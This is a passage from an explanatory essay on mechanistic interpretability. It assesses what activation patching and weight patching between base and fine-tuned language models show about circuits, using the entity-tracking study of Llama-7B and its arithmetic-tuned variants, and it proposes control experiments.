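"Position" here seems to mean a description's place in the list, not a token count. Prakash and colleagues changed the layout of the alternate prompt and checked whether the Position Transmitters still led the model to the expected object. Accuracy was 0.35 when they added irrelevant text at the start and 0.38 when they removed the commas. It fell to 0.25 when they added another box description at the start, as expected if the model counts descriptions from the beginning. Changing "is in" to "is not in" for the relevant box reduced it to 0.18, so the signal also depends on the stated relation between the object and the box. But even the first two changes left accuracy below 0.4, and the researchers regard this account as speculative.

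Later work suggests that position is only part of the signal. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied similar look-up tasks in nine newer models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 items, position determined the answer near the beginning and the end, but in the middle it explained only about 20 percent of a small Gemma model's predictions. The models also used a lexical mechanism, which finds the answer through the item that the question mentions, and a reflexive mechanism, which uses a direct pointer to the answer.

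In the box task, the reflexive mechanism is more likely than the lexical one. In "the bell is in Box F", the object comes first, and a transformer cannot carry information backwards from "F" to "bell". Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that this order rules out the lexical mechanism. A reflexive pointer has an effect only if the object it points to also appears in the prompt that receives the patch. In the example prompts of Prakash and colleagues, the alternate prompt's answer never appears in the original prompt, so their position test would have missed such a pointer. We don't know whether Llama-7B uses one. If it does, the Position Transmitters may carry more than position, and an improvement in what they transmit may not be limited to positional information.

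### Llama's circuit inside the fine-tuned models

Having mapped the circuit in Llama-7B, Prakash and colleagues tested whether the same heads were enough in the other models. They kept the 72 members, replaced the outputs of all other heads with their means, and left every MLP in place. They measured faithfulness, the circuit's accuracy divided by that of the full model:

| Model | Full model | Llama-7B's circuit | Faithfulness |
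|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Circuits of the same size but with random heads had accuracies of 0.00 to 0.01. This is worse than guessing one of the seven objects, so removing most of the important heads evidently breaks the model. The comparison shows that the choice of heads matters, but any reasonable circuit would do better than random heads.

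A faithfulness of 0.89 also makes Llama's circuit seem more complete than it is, because a circuit that only brought Goat up to Llama's own accuracy would already score 0.80 (0.66/0.82). The share of the fine-tuning gain that the circuit recovers is a more useful measure. In Goat, the circuit reached an accuracy of 0.73, which is 0.07 above the full Llama model and about 44 percent of the 0.16 gap between the two full models. In FLoat, the share was about 38 percent. More than half of the gain therefore depended on heads outside Llama's circuit. Some of the recovered gain may also come from the MLPs, since each circuit ran with the fine-tuned model's own.

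Prakash and colleagues repeated the search in Goat and FLoat to find the additional heads. Each search gave a circuit of 175 heads in the same four groups, with a faithfulness of 0.99 in Goat and 1.00 in FLoat. They conclude that fine-tuning added components to the circuit. The difference in size is weak evidence for this, because they started the search with 90 heads in Llama-7B and 200 in the other two models. For example, they kept all five of the Structure Readers they started with in Llama-7B and 39 of 40 in Goat, so that group grew mainly because they let more heads into it. The incomplete performance of Llama-7B's circuit in Goat and FLoat is better evidence that additional heads matter there, although the larger circuit also works in Llama-7B.

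They describe Goat's circuit as approximately a superset of Llama's. Compared group by group, however, Goat's circuit contains only 54 of the 72 members of Llama's: 27 of the 40 Value Fetchers, six of the seven Position Transmitters, 16 of the 20 Position Detectors and all five Structure Readers. FLoat's circuit also contains 54, with one more Position Transmitter and one fewer Position Detector than Goat's.

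Some of the missing heads changed groups. Five Value Fetchers in Llama-7B, including L15H13, appear among the Position Transmitters in Goat. Both groups act at the last token, so ignoring group names, Goat's circuit contains 59 of the 72 heads. The five heads may have taken on a different role, or they may do both jobs and have scored differently in the two searches. L21H3, which Prakash and colleagues use to illustrate the Value Fetchers, is absent from FLoat's circuit. It may still be active there, since pruning removes heads whose work others can cover. But "superset" is too strong a description when a quarter of the original heads are missing from their groups.

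In the abstract on the conference website, Prakash and colleagues write that the original and fine-tuned models use the same circuit, but in the full paper's abstract they write "primarily the same circuit". The more cautious wording fits the results better, because the models share the four groups and many of the heads, but their circuits are not identical.

### Copying heads from Goat and FLoat into Llama

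To find which of the four steps accounted for the higher accuracy, Prakash and colleagues ran Goat and Llama-7B on the same prompts and copied head outputs from Goat into Llama-7B, one group of heads at a time. They then repeated this with FLoat in place of Goat, so every patch went from a fine-tuned model into the base model.

They took the heads from the donor's circuit instead of Llama's. In the three groups with a known function, they copied only the heads that the mask had linked to that function. Because they did not know what the Structure Readers did, they copied all of them:

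| Group | Position | Copied from Goat-7B | Copied from FLoat-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure Reader | First mention of the label | 39 of 39 | 38 of 38 |
| Position Detector | Label in the question | 18 of 40 | 22 of 40 |
| Position Transmitter | Last token | 15 of 28 | 13 of 29 |
| Value Fetcher | Last token | 56 of 68 | 60 of 68 |

Copying the Value Fetchers alone raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model, about 0.82, for a recovery score of about 1. Copying the Position Transmitters also gave a substantial part of the gain, but Prakash and colleagues show the amount only in a bar chart. They report no comparable gain from the Position Detectors or the Structure Readers.

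The outputs of these heads evidently remained compatible with the base model, even though full fine-tuning had adjusted all of FLoat's weights. Training could have moved the relevant information to different directions in the residual stream, or changed the size of the vectors that encode it, and Llama's later layers might then have been unable to use the copied outputs.

The gains from the two groups overlap, because the outputs of Goat's Value Fetchers reflect any improvement in the positional information they receive from Goat's Position Transmitters. The experiment therefore does not show that the Value Fetchers' own weights changed.

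Patching the Position Transmitters gives a more specific result, because Llama-7B's Value Fetchers, with unchanged weights, then perform better using the information from Goat. At least some of Llama's errors must therefore arise before the final look-up, when the model computes which position to retrieve from. Prakash and colleagues describe the Position Transmitters as sending "augmented positional information".

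They also conclude that the Value Fetchers in the fine-tuned models encode an improved representation of the correct object, but the patch alone cannot establish this. If Goat's heads attend more to "bell" and less to the other six objects, copying their outputs would raise accuracy even if the information stored at "bell" were the same as in Llama. Better attention is likely part of the explanation, given the gain from the Position Transmitters. Copying the value vectors and the attention weights separately would show how much each contributes.

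The groups also differ in size, which makes their gains hard to compare. The Value Fetcher patch from Goat replaced 56 head outputs, nearly four times as many as the Position Transmitter patch. It may have recovered more partly because it replaced more of the model's computation at the position where the prediction appears. The number of heads doesn't fully explain the gains, though, because patching 15 Position Transmitters evidently helped more than patching 39 Structure Readers.

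### Improved heads or additional heads

Prakash and colleagues conclude from these experiments that fine-tuning "enhances, rather than fundamentally alters" the way the model works. The same kinds of heads, at the same positions and in the same order, retrieve the object before and after arithmetic training. This is good evidence that Goat and FLoat did not learn an entirely new method for the task.

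It is less clear whether the existing heads improved or others joined them. Only 27 heads are Value Fetchers in both Llama's and Goat's circuits, so at least 29 of the 56 that the researchers copied from Goat were not Value Fetchers in Llama's. For FLoat, the same calculation gives at least 33 of 60. So the patches that recovered the full gain included outputs from many heads that Llama's circuit had not used for this step. Nine of Goat's 68 Value Fetchers are in the last layer, while Llama's circuit has no Value Fetchers above layer 29.

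Prakash and colleagues suggest that the gain comes partly because shared heads encode the relevant information better and partly because additional heads contribute more of it. They did not test the two explanations separately. An experimenter could do so by copying just the 27 shared Value Fetchers from Goat into Llama-7B, and then just the others. If the shared heads recovered most of the gain, that would considerably strengthen the claim that training improved an existing step. The necessary code is in the notebook they published for the cross-model experiment.

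They also patched activations only from the fine-tuned models into Llama, so the results do not show whether the fine-tuned models need their own Value Fetcher outputs to keep their advantage. If Goat kept an accuracy near 0.82 with Llama's Value Fetcher outputs patched in, it would have to have another way to get the right answer.

The cross-model results exclude Vicuna because its accuracy was only 0.01 above Llama's, too small a gap for a meaningful recovery score. Vicuna's stable circuit shows that training on conversations left entity tracking largely intact, but the experiment cannot show how such training improves a skill. All the evidence about improvement comes from two models trained on the same arithmetic data.

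It is also uncertain how far the conclusion extends to other skills. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, a later study of models learning mathematical tasks, criticizes Prakash and colleagues for choosing a task on which the base model already did well. Llama-7B's accuracy was almost five times chance, so it must have had a working mechanism before arithmetic training. A base model that performs at chance might have no such mechanism to improve, and its later layers might be unable to use the outputs of a fine-tuned model's heads.

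## What a gain in the patched base model establishes

Copying 56 head outputs from Goat-7B raised Llama-7B's accuracy on the box task from 0.66 to about 0.82, and Prakash and colleagues concluded that arithmetic training had improved what those heads encode. Getting from the higher score to the improved heads takes five premises:

1. On the tested prompts, the base model scores higher with the copied activations than with its own.
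2. The gain comes from what the copied activations contain, and not merely from the loss of the activations they replaced.
3. That content concerns the prompt at hand. It is not a general push that would raise the score whatever the prompt asked.
4. The component performs a step of the task, instead of passing on an answer that earlier layers had already worked out.
5. Training changed how the component performs that step, so the difference does not come entirely from better inputs.

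The patch measures only the first of these directly. Sun and colleagues likewise define the method as a test of whether a component's fine-tuned activation is sufficient to restore an effect in the base model on the same input. The result also depends on the rest of the base model, because its remaining heads and MLPs have to turn the copied activations into an answer, and the same activations might have no effect in a different model.

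Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, draw the same line for interventions in general. Suppose an experimenter changes some activations and the model refuses more requests. This shows that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that the experimenter has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect extends to new kinds of request. Several mechanisms may fit the same result, and only further interventions can separate them. For the patched base model, at least three rival explanations fit a higher score. (Whether the improvement came from the component's inputs needs experiments on weights, which the next section takes up.)

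### Heads that already carry the answer

Some patches succeed by construction. *Refit the Probe* (2026) copied activations between two inputs in a fine-tuned version of Mamba-130M, a small non-transformer language model with a residual stream. Overwriting the stream at the answer position after the last block gave a recovery of exactly 1, since only the normalisation and the unembedding remained. The study treats this value as a check on the code. A recovery of 0.975 on a task about odd and even counts was the informative result, because that patch was made one block earlier, so the last block still had to process the corrupted history at other positions.

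The Value Fetchers are close enough to the output for this to matter. Of the 68 in Goat's circuit, 59 are in the upper half of the network. Prakash and colleagues also selected the group for its direct effect on the output, so Goat's answer reaches the output through these heads. If Goat has identified the bell as the object in Box F, their outputs should favour "bell", leaving little for Llama to compute. An improvement in any earlier step would also show up in these outputs.

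Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the problem with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A first-layer head moves information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a second-layer neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Copying the neuron's activation from a clean run fully restores the answer, even though the neuron needs the head to produce that activation. They describe a successful patch like this as finding a cross-section of the circuit, a place that all the necessary information passes through. By that reading, Goat's advantage passes through the Value Fetchers but may arise elsewhere.

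Still, the patch could have recovered less than the full gain, because Llama's own weights computed more than 900 other heads and every MLP, and their combined output could have outweighed the copied heads. The heads in the last layer are also unlikely to explain the whole result, because that layer contains nine of Goat's 68 Value Fetchers but only four of FLoat's, and the patch from FLoat also recovered the full gain.

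A better reply comes from the Position Transmitters, which are in layers 10 to 19 of Goat. Prakash and colleagues copied only the 15 that they had linked to the object's position in the list. If these outputs carry the position but not the object itself, Llama's own later heads had to look the object up, so the gain cannot come from copying a finished answer. However, five of the 28 Position Transmitters in Goat's circuit were Value Fetchers in Llama's. If some of those five were among the 15 and still fetch the object, part of the gain could come from a finished answer. Repeating the patch without them would settle whether it does.

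Some experiments test more directly whether a patch only copies the answer. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied prompts in which the model has to continue a pattern such as A, B, A with arbitrary words. The donor and recipient were the same model, but the donor's prompt contained ten examples of the pattern and the recipient's only one. In Gemma 2-2B, accuracy was 17 percent with one example and 99 percent with ten. Copying activations from only the retrieval heads, which recover the predicted word at the end of the computation, raised the recipient's accuracy to 67 percent. Copying activations from all three groups of heads in the circuit raised it to 88 percent. Wessel argues that injecting the answer would have produced 99 percent, so the shortfall suggests that the model was computing the rule.

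That argument is not very strong, because the recipient's other heads can outweigh an injected answer, so injecting an answer can leave accuracy below the donor's too. It would also count against the Value Fetcher patch, which did reach the donor's accuracy. Wessel's other test is more convincing. The donor's prompt followed the same rule as the recipient's but shared no words with it, so its activations could not contain the right answer. Wessel copied activations only from the heads that work out the pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 60 to 83 percent, as much as with a donor prompt that used the same words. In Gemma, it rose to 54 percent, compared with 71 percent with the same words, so Gemma's heads seem to carry both the rule and something specific to the words.

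A similar test would work for the box task. The donor's prompt would list seven different objects but contain a question about the same place in the list. Copied Value Fetchers should then push Llama towards an object that is not in its own prompt, while copied Position Transmitters could still help it find the right one. Changing the objects may reduce accuracy, so Goat's activations should be compared with Llama's own activations from the donor's prompt. If Goat's Position Transmitters did better than Llama's, it would be hard to explain the advantage by a copied answer.

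### Interference in the base model

A base model may already have the information it needs but answer wrongly because other components interfere. A patch could then improve the answer by removing or outweighing that interference, even if fine-tuning had not improved the information in the copied heads.

Prakash and colleagues found signs of this in Llama-7B. They kept the 175 heads in Goat's circuit, with Llama's own weights, and replaced the outputs of all other heads with their means. Accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.77, which closed about 69 percent of the gap between Llama and Goat without any fine-tuned activations. With 500 prompts, a difference of 0.11 is too large to attribute to chance. The same operation raised Vicuna's accuracy from 0.67 to 0.76. Random circuits of the same size scored 0.00 in both models, so removing heads does not help in general.

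They suspect "negative heads", which lower the probability of the correct object. This is plausible because their pruning kept only heads that contributed positively to performance, so negative heads were likely to end up outside the circuit, where mean ablation removed their effect.

The results in the fine-tuned models fit the same explanation. The full Goat model had an accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.81 when only its circuit was intact, so removing the other heads did not help. Perhaps arithmetic training had already weakened the interference, or had made the circuit's signal strong enough to override it. Goat may also have been near the highest accuracy this mechanism can reach. Copying Goat's outputs for the heads *outside* its circuit into Llama would help decide between these explanations. If accuracy rose, training must have changed those heads too, and a search confined to the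 circuit would have missed that change.

The figure of 0.77 weakens the original conclusion less than it seems to. The ablation removed heads outside Goat's circuit, whereas the cross-model patch replaced heads inside it and left the outside heads running on Llama's weights. So the patch cannot have worked by removing the same interference, although it may have overcome it. The ablation result also depends heavily on the choice of circuit. When Llama kept only the heads in FLoat's circuit, which also has 175, its accuracy was 0.69, an increase small enough to be due to chance. Yet copying the activations of FLoat's Value Fetchers into Llama recovered the full gain.

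There remains the possibility that the replaced heads were themselves a source of interference. Let A(v) be the base model's accuracy when the chosen heads output v. Write o_B for their usual output in the base model, o_F for their output in the fine-tuned model and m for their mean output in the base model. The gain then splits into two parts:

A(o_F) − A(o_B) = [A(m) − A(o_B)] + [A(o_F) − A(m)]

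The first bracket is the effect of removing the base model's head contributions on this prompt, and the second is the effect of adding the fine-tuned model's contributions in their place. If the first bracket accounts for most of the gain, the patch helped mainly by removing the base model's contributions.

Prakash and colleagues did not measure A(m) for the heads they copied, but they removed the corresponding groups of heads from Llama's own circuit. Accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.19 without the Value Fetchers and to 0.23 without the Position Transmitters, so the first bracket is strongly negative for those heads. It is probably also negative for Goat's larger groups, because they include many of the same heads. If so, the copied outputs must have supplied something useful. This does not prove that they supplied better information, because a stronger version of the same signal could also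 outweigh the interference. Rescaling Llama's own head outputs to the size of Goat's, without changing their direction, would test this possibility.

### Help that is not specific to the task

The copied activations might also contain a general tendency that raises the score, such as a tendency in the box task to answer with a word from the prompt. Llama-7B is wrong on 34 percent of the prompts, but its accuracy does not show how many of these errors are wrong objects and how many are unrelated words. A push towards objects in general would correct some of the unrelated-word errors without improving tracking. Picking an object at random gives an accuracy of only 0.14, so such a push could not explain the whole performance, but the gain in question is just 0.16. Scoring the model only among the seven objects would remove this problem.

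Copying heads with no known role in a task can also raise accuracy. As a control, Wessel copied randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised accuracy from 59.5 to 66.5 percent on one rule and from 66.5 to 72.5 percent on the other. Copying the whole circuit raised accuracy on the first rule to 94.5 percent, so the random heads produced a fifth of that gain. In Gemma, random heads lowered accuracy, from 16.5 to 9 percent and from 57 to 47 percent. Each figure comes from 200 prompts, so some of this is noise. But a gain of six or seven points is evidently not enough on its own to show that the chosen heads are special.

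The choice of prompts can also create an apparent gain. If an experimenter tests a patch only on prompts the base model gets wrong, the base model's score cannot fall, and any disturbance that changes some of its answers will look like partial recovery. Copying in a random vector of the same size would show how much of the gain to discount.

If Goat's heads also helped Llama look up facts in other kinds of prompt, fine-tuning would still have improved them, and only the label "entity tracking" would be too narrow. But if the patch also raised scores on tasks that don't involve retrieving words from a prompt, we could learn little from it about any step in the box task.

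### Interpretable coordinates and fitted directions

Experimenters can copy what they have a hypothesis about or what differs most between the two models, and success means something different in each case. Todd and colleagues did both in their study of questions such as "What month is four months after June?" Their hypothesis concerned Fourier features, the coordinates that place a number on a circle. Copying the fine-tuned model's more regular circles into Llama-3.1-8B raised accuracy only from 36.3 to 37.3 percent.

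Besides the task LoRA, which they trained on correct answers, Todd and colleagues trained a geometry LoRA whose only objective was to bring the circles closer to an ideal shape. It was never trained on correct answers, yet it reached an accuracy of 73.3 percent, slightly above the task LoRA's 71.9 percent. Copying its circle coordinates into the base model was just as ineffective as copying the task LoRA's. Since training the model to have better circles worked but supplying those circles directly did not, training must have changed something else too.

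To find out what, they recorded the residual stream at the last token after layer 18 in both models for every prompt. They subtracted one model's vectors from the other's and used singular value decomposition to find the k directions that captured most of the difference. If the columns of V are those directions, the patch is

h_B ← h_B + V Vᵀ (h_F − h_B)

where h_B and h_F are the residual stream vectors of the base and fine-tuned models. Everything outside the k directions stays as it was in the base model. The accuracies, in percent, were as follows:

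| What the patch copied | From the task LoRA | From the geometry LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 direction | 54.1 | 49.2 |
| 4 directions | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| 16 directions | 65.5 | 68.9 |
| 64 directions | 71.3 | 73.0 |
| 64 random directions | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| No patch (the fine-tuned model itself) | 71.9 | 73.3 |

Todd and colleagues say that patching 16 directions recovers about 91 to 94 percent of the fine-tuned models' performance. They get this figure by dividing the patched model's accuracy by the fine-tuned model's, and by that measure the unpatched base model would already score about 50 percent. Patching 16 directions closes 82 percent of the accuracy gap between the base and fine-tuned models for the task LoRA, and 88 percent for the geometry LoRA. Patching 64 directions from the geometry LoRA closes 99 percent.

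These figures are high for a small part of a vector with 4,096 entries, but the way the directions were chosen makes high figures likely. Singular value decomposition finds the set of k directions that leaves the smallest squared difference between the two models, so the patch is the closest approximation of that size to replacing the whole vector. Replacing the whole vector was almost certain to work here. Each LoRA changed a single MLP, in layer 3 or 4, so the two models had identical weights above layer 18. With the whole vector replaced, the base model could differ from the fine-tuned one only in what its upper layers read from earlier positions.

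The directions also came from the same 1,074 prompts that Todd and colleagues used for scoring, so part of the fit may be specific to those prompts. Finding the directions on half the prompts and scoring on the other half would show how much this affects the result. The effect is probably modest, because there are so few directions and so many prompts.

A small patch can fail even when its directions are selected by difference. Todd and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama to break lines of text at a fixed width. The average error was 13.5 characters for the base model and 7.3 for the geometry LoRA. Copying the 16 directions with the largest differences after layer 5 into the base model raised its error to 16.1, and recovering 68 percent of the improvement took 1,024 directions. The largest differences between two models evidently need not be the ones that help with the task.

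Even a successful patch of this kind reveals little about the mechanism. It shows that the relevant difference is present at that position and that a few directions capture it, but someone still has to test what those directions encode. The circles were a more demanding test because Todd and colleagues had specified them in advance, so the prediction could fail, and it did.

They then tested what the 16 directions represent by replacing the values along them with values from other prompts. January is month 1 and June is month 6, so "nine months after January" and "four months after June" both have a sum of 10. Copying the task LoRA's values from another prompt with the same sum gave an accuracy of 59.8 percent, and using the average over all prompts with the same sum gave 62.9 percent. When the other prompt shared only the number of months to add, accuracy was 19.1 percent, well below the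 base model's own. The geometry LoRA showed the same pattern.

This is good evidence that the useful content depends on the question and isn't a general push. Todd and colleagues conclude that the directions mainly represent the sum. However, two prompts with the same sum also have the same answer, here October, so the directions could represent the answer instead. Using "Sixteen months after June" as the donor prompt could distinguish the two, because its sum is 22 but its answer is still October. If its values worked as well as those from a prompt with a sum of 10, the directions would be better described as representing the answer.

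### Controls that separate the explanations

Each explanation makes a different prediction about what happens when the experimenter changes one part of the patch:

| Control | What the experimenter does | Result that would weaken the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Random heads | Copies equally many randomly chosen heads from the same layers and positions | A similar gain, which would mean that the particular heads hardly matter |
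| Different input | Copies the chosen heads' fine-tuned activations from another prompt | A similar gain, which would mean that their content need not fit the question |
| Mean ablation | Replaces the chosen heads' outputs in the base model with their averages | A similar gain, which would mean that removing the old outputs is enough |
| Unrelated task | Applies the same patch where the fine-tuned model has no advantage | A gain there too, which would point to a general benefit |
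| Held-out prompts | Selects heads or directions on one set of prompts and scores on another | A much smaller gain, which would mean that the selection had exploited chance |

Random heads have to come from the same layers as the patched heads, or the comparison confuses the choice of heads with their distance from the output. A control for Goat's Value Fetchers would need as many last-layer heads as the original patch, and more than one random draw. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), which traces how hints in a prompt change a model's answer, patched heads between prompts with and without the hint. Random sets of 8 or 16 heads recovered only 0.02 to 0.08 on average across four models, but the best of 30 random sets in Gemma-2-2b reached 0.29. With only that draw, the choice of heads would have seemed to matter much less than it does.

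Controls that use activations from a different input need a similar range of draws. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), a study of prompts that override a word's usual meaning, repeated its patches 50 times per model with activations from a randomly chosen other item. In every model, activations from the matching item recovered more than the best of the 50 controls. As the months task shows, a donor that shares one chosen property with the recipient's prompt is even more informative, because it can identify what information the activations carry.

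*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) adds a simple check: patch a prompt with its own activations and confirm that nothing changes. Between two checkpoints, this means copying the base model's activations back into the base model. The paper also warns against reading too much into small shifts in probability, because a patch that changes the probabilities but not the order of the answers has affected the model without showing that a computation was transferred. The gain in the box task avoids this problem because Prakash and colleagues measured accuracy.

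No single control rules out every alternative explanation for a gain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, notes that a patch may restore a score for an accidental reason, and calls for several kinds of evidence before anyone claims to have found a circuit. Patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement circuit should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to held-out examples. A patch that passes all these tests may still work by activating a dormant pathway that the base model does not use on ordinary inputs.

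For their cross-model patches, Prakash and colleagues report none of the five controls in the table. They ran their random circuits with all other heads ablated, so those results do not show how patching in the activations of 56 random Goat heads would affect an otherwise intact Llama.

Some of their other results partly fill the gap. Patching the 39 Structure Readers from Goat brought no comparable gain, which provides a rough control for the number of heads. But these heads act at a different position and mostly in earlier layers, so they are a poor match for the Value Fetchers. The lack of a separate test set is less worrying, because Prakash and colleagues chose the heads for their roles inside Goat and FLoat, not for how much they raised Llama's accuracy. The most useful additional controls would be patching random heads from the same layers and using a donor prompt with different objects.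 Both need only the models and prompts that the study already used.

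## Telling where a change takes effect from where it was written

Copying Goat's Value Fetcher outputs into Llama-7B recovered the whole gain on the box task, but it did not show that arithmetic training had changed those heads. A head's output depends both on its weights and on the residual stream that reaches it, and either could have improved. Write f(u, θ) for the output of a component with input u and weights θ. An activation patch replaces f(u_B, θ_B) with f(u_F, θ_F), and the difference between them has two parts:

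f(u_F, θ_F) − f(u_B, θ_B) = [f(u_B, θ_F) − f(u_B, θ_B)] + [f(u_F, θ_F) − f(u_B, θ_F)]

The first bracket is the effect of giving the component its new weights while keeping its old input. The second is the effect of then giving it the new input. The patch makes both changes at once, so a high recovery score identifies a site of effect, meaning a component whose copied activations change the output. The component is a source of the change only if changes in its own weights produce part of the gain.

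A change can take effect many layers away from where it was written. In the months experiment by Todd and colleagues, patching after layer 18 recovered nearly the whole gain, although training had changed only an MLP in layer 3 or 4.

### A two-step example

Suppose a model computes its answer in two steps. Step 1 multiplies the input x by a weight w₁ to get a, and step 2 multiplies a by a weight w₂ to get b, the logit difference in favour of the right answer. With x = 1, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3, the base model gets a = 1 and b = 3. Fine-tuning raises w₁ to 2 and leaves w₂ alone, so the fine-tuned model gets a = 2 and b = 6. An experimenter can now copy four things into the base model:

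| Copied into the base model | a | b | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1's activation (a = 2) | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Step 2's activation (b = 6) | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Step 1's weight (w₁ = 2) | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Step 2's weight (w₂ = 3) | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Copying step 2's activation restores the whole gain because that activation already includes the improvement from step 1. Step 2's weight is the same in both models, so copying it restores nothing. An experimenter who patched only activations would give the two steps equal scores and could easily credit the improvement to step 2.

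### Moving weights instead of activations

Sun and colleagues developed Weight Patching to find where a change was written. The method keeps the prompt fixed and copies one component's weights from the fine-tuned model into the base model. That component then receives the residual stream from the base model's own layers below it, so it cannot pass on improvements that fine-tuning made in lower layers.

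They applied the method to instruction following in Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B, each paired with its instruction-tuned version. The instructions came from a benchmark called IFEval and included using no commas, adding a title and writing only in capital letters. They measured recovery inside the model:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on several hundred prompts with the instruction and again without it. At a fixed token position, subtract one residual stream vector from the other and average the differences. The average, v, is a direction that represents the instruction.
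2. Do this at many layers, add each direction to the base model's residual stream, and keep the layer where this best restores instruction following. The default was layer 17 of 28 in the 3B model, 20 of 32 in the 8B model and 27 of 40 in the 13B model.
3. Run both models on a separate set of prompts with the instruction, and measure the similarity s between v and the residual stream at the chosen layer.
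4. Give the base model the fine-tuned weights of one component, run it on the same prompts, and measure s again.
5. Divide the rise in s by the gap between the two models, and average over the prompts.

If B_c is the base model with component c's weights taken from the fine-tuned model F, the score is

E_w(c) = average over x of [s(B_c, x) − s(B, x)] / [s(F, x) − s(B, x)]

For comparison, they calculated an activation score in the same way, except that in step 4 they copied the component's activation.

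They moved all of a neuron's weights, which are the two sets that determine its activation and the vector it writes to the residual stream. For a head, they moved only the query and output matrices, because heads in the 3B and 8B models share keys and values. This precaution is sensible, but a head could score 0 even if training had greatly improved its values. It also puts heads at a disadvantage in any comparison with neurons.

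The 3B model has 229,376 neurons, and testing them all exactly took about 25 hours on three graphics cards. For the 13B model it took about 20 days. Sun and colleagues therefore did most of their neuron-level work with a first-order approximation, like the one for activation patches but with changes in weights:

s(B_c, x) − s(B, x) ≈ Σ (θ_F − θ_B) · ∂s/∂θ

The sum runs over the component's weights. This estimate took 6 seconds for the 3B model and 28 seconds for the 13B model. It agreed with exact patching on 80 percent of the top 1,000 neurons in the 3B model, but on only 53 percent in the 8B model and 49 percent in the 13B model. It works reasonably well for listing candidates, but in the larger models about half of the list would be different under exact patching.

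### Early neurons and middle-layer heads

On the capital-letters task, activation scores in the 3B model were highest for attention heads in the middle layers, while weight scores were highest for neurons in the early layers. Few components ranked near the top on both scores.

Sun and colleagues interpret this to mean that early neurons turn the instruction into an internal signal, heads in the middle layers collect that signal and pass it on, and neurons in later layers convert it into text. To study the later layers, they measured how close a patch brought the base model's next-token probabilities to those of the fine-tuned model, because the direction v is read out too early to capture these layers' effects. Attention patterns support the proposed role of the middle-layer heads, since the important heads attend much more to the instruction in the fine-tuned model than in the base model.

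They also removed and restored whole groups of components. Removing a few of the heads with the highest activation scores sharply reduced performance, but restoring those heads in the base model recovered little of it. Removing the early neurons with the highest weight scores reduced performance more, and restoring them recovered considerably more.

In a related test on all three models, they moved the weights of the top 5 percent of components into the base model, and choosing those components by weight score consistently worked better. This is partly expected, because only the weight-based ranking was designed to predict the effect of moving weights. In the two-step example, step 2 would fail the same test despite its perfect activation score. The result is still useful because the test measures whether the model follows instructions, not just whether an internal vector points the right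 way.

To connect the two rankings, they took the 20 heads with the highest activation scores and, for each one, identified the 200 neurons that best supplied it. On average, 34 to 37 percent of these neurons, depending on the model, were also on the list from Weight Patching. There are too many neurons for chance to explain this overlap. However, considerable agreement was likely anyway, because both lists come from multiplying the same weight changes by gradients of the same similarity score.

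### When a changed component needs changed inputs

Weight Patching can miss a source when the gain depends on two weight changes together. Suppose the base weights in the two-step model are w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0, and fine-tuning raises them to 2 and 3, so the fine-tuned model gets b = 6. Moving only w₁ into the base model gives 2 × 0 = 0, and moving only w₂ gives 0 × 3 = 0, so both steps score 0. Moving both weights at once would reveal their joint effect, but an experimenter who screens components one at a time has no reason to try that pair.

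The problem is probably worse in later layers. A component in the first layer receives almost the same input in both models, but one in layer 15 may have adapted during training to signals that the base model's lower layers do not produce. Its new weights may therefore have little effect in the base model. Activation scores have the opposite bias, because a late activation includes every improvement below it. The methods could therefore have produced some of the difference in depth that Sun and colleagues found, even if training changed all layers to a similar degree. I trust the evidence that the early neurons are sources more than any suggestion that the middle-layer heads are not.

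Their own results suggest that early neurons matter in combination. No single one accounted for much of the behaviour, but removing a fairly small set of them made it collapse suddenly. The first-order approximation is poorly suited to effects like this because it adds up small changes around the base model.

The method also depends on the direction v. Only six IFEval tasks gave a direction strong enough to use, so the findings may not apply to instructions that the model represents less compactly. "Source" here refers to the difference between two checkpoints, so Weight Patching does not count weights that training hardly changed, even though the base model may already use them to perform most of the steps.

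### Fine-tuned weights at chosen tokens

A component's weights process every token in the prompt, but they may matter at only one or two. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore switches between the base and fine-tuned models' weights from one token to the next, to find where a model retrieves a fact it learned in fine-tuning. The model might attach the fact to a name as soon as it processes the name, or look it up at the last token, just before it answers.

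An earlier version of the paper, *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, describes the design. They generated data for 1,000 invented films with real actors and wrote just under 10,000 short training texts from it. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 1.1 2B (a Gemma checkpoint that already followed instructions). A typical test prompt is "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", and the right continuation is the name of the co-star. For each component c and token position t, a mask γ determines which weights the model uses:

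θ_c(t) = θ_c of the fine-tuned model if γ_c(t) = 1, and θ_c of the base model if γ_c(t) = 0

The keys and values stay in the cache, so a later token can attend to those from an earlier token, whichever weights were used to compute them.

Nief and colleagues first swapped all the weights at selected positions. Using fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token recovered all or nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance in all four models. Using them everywhere except at those positions left performance near zero, about the same as the base model's.

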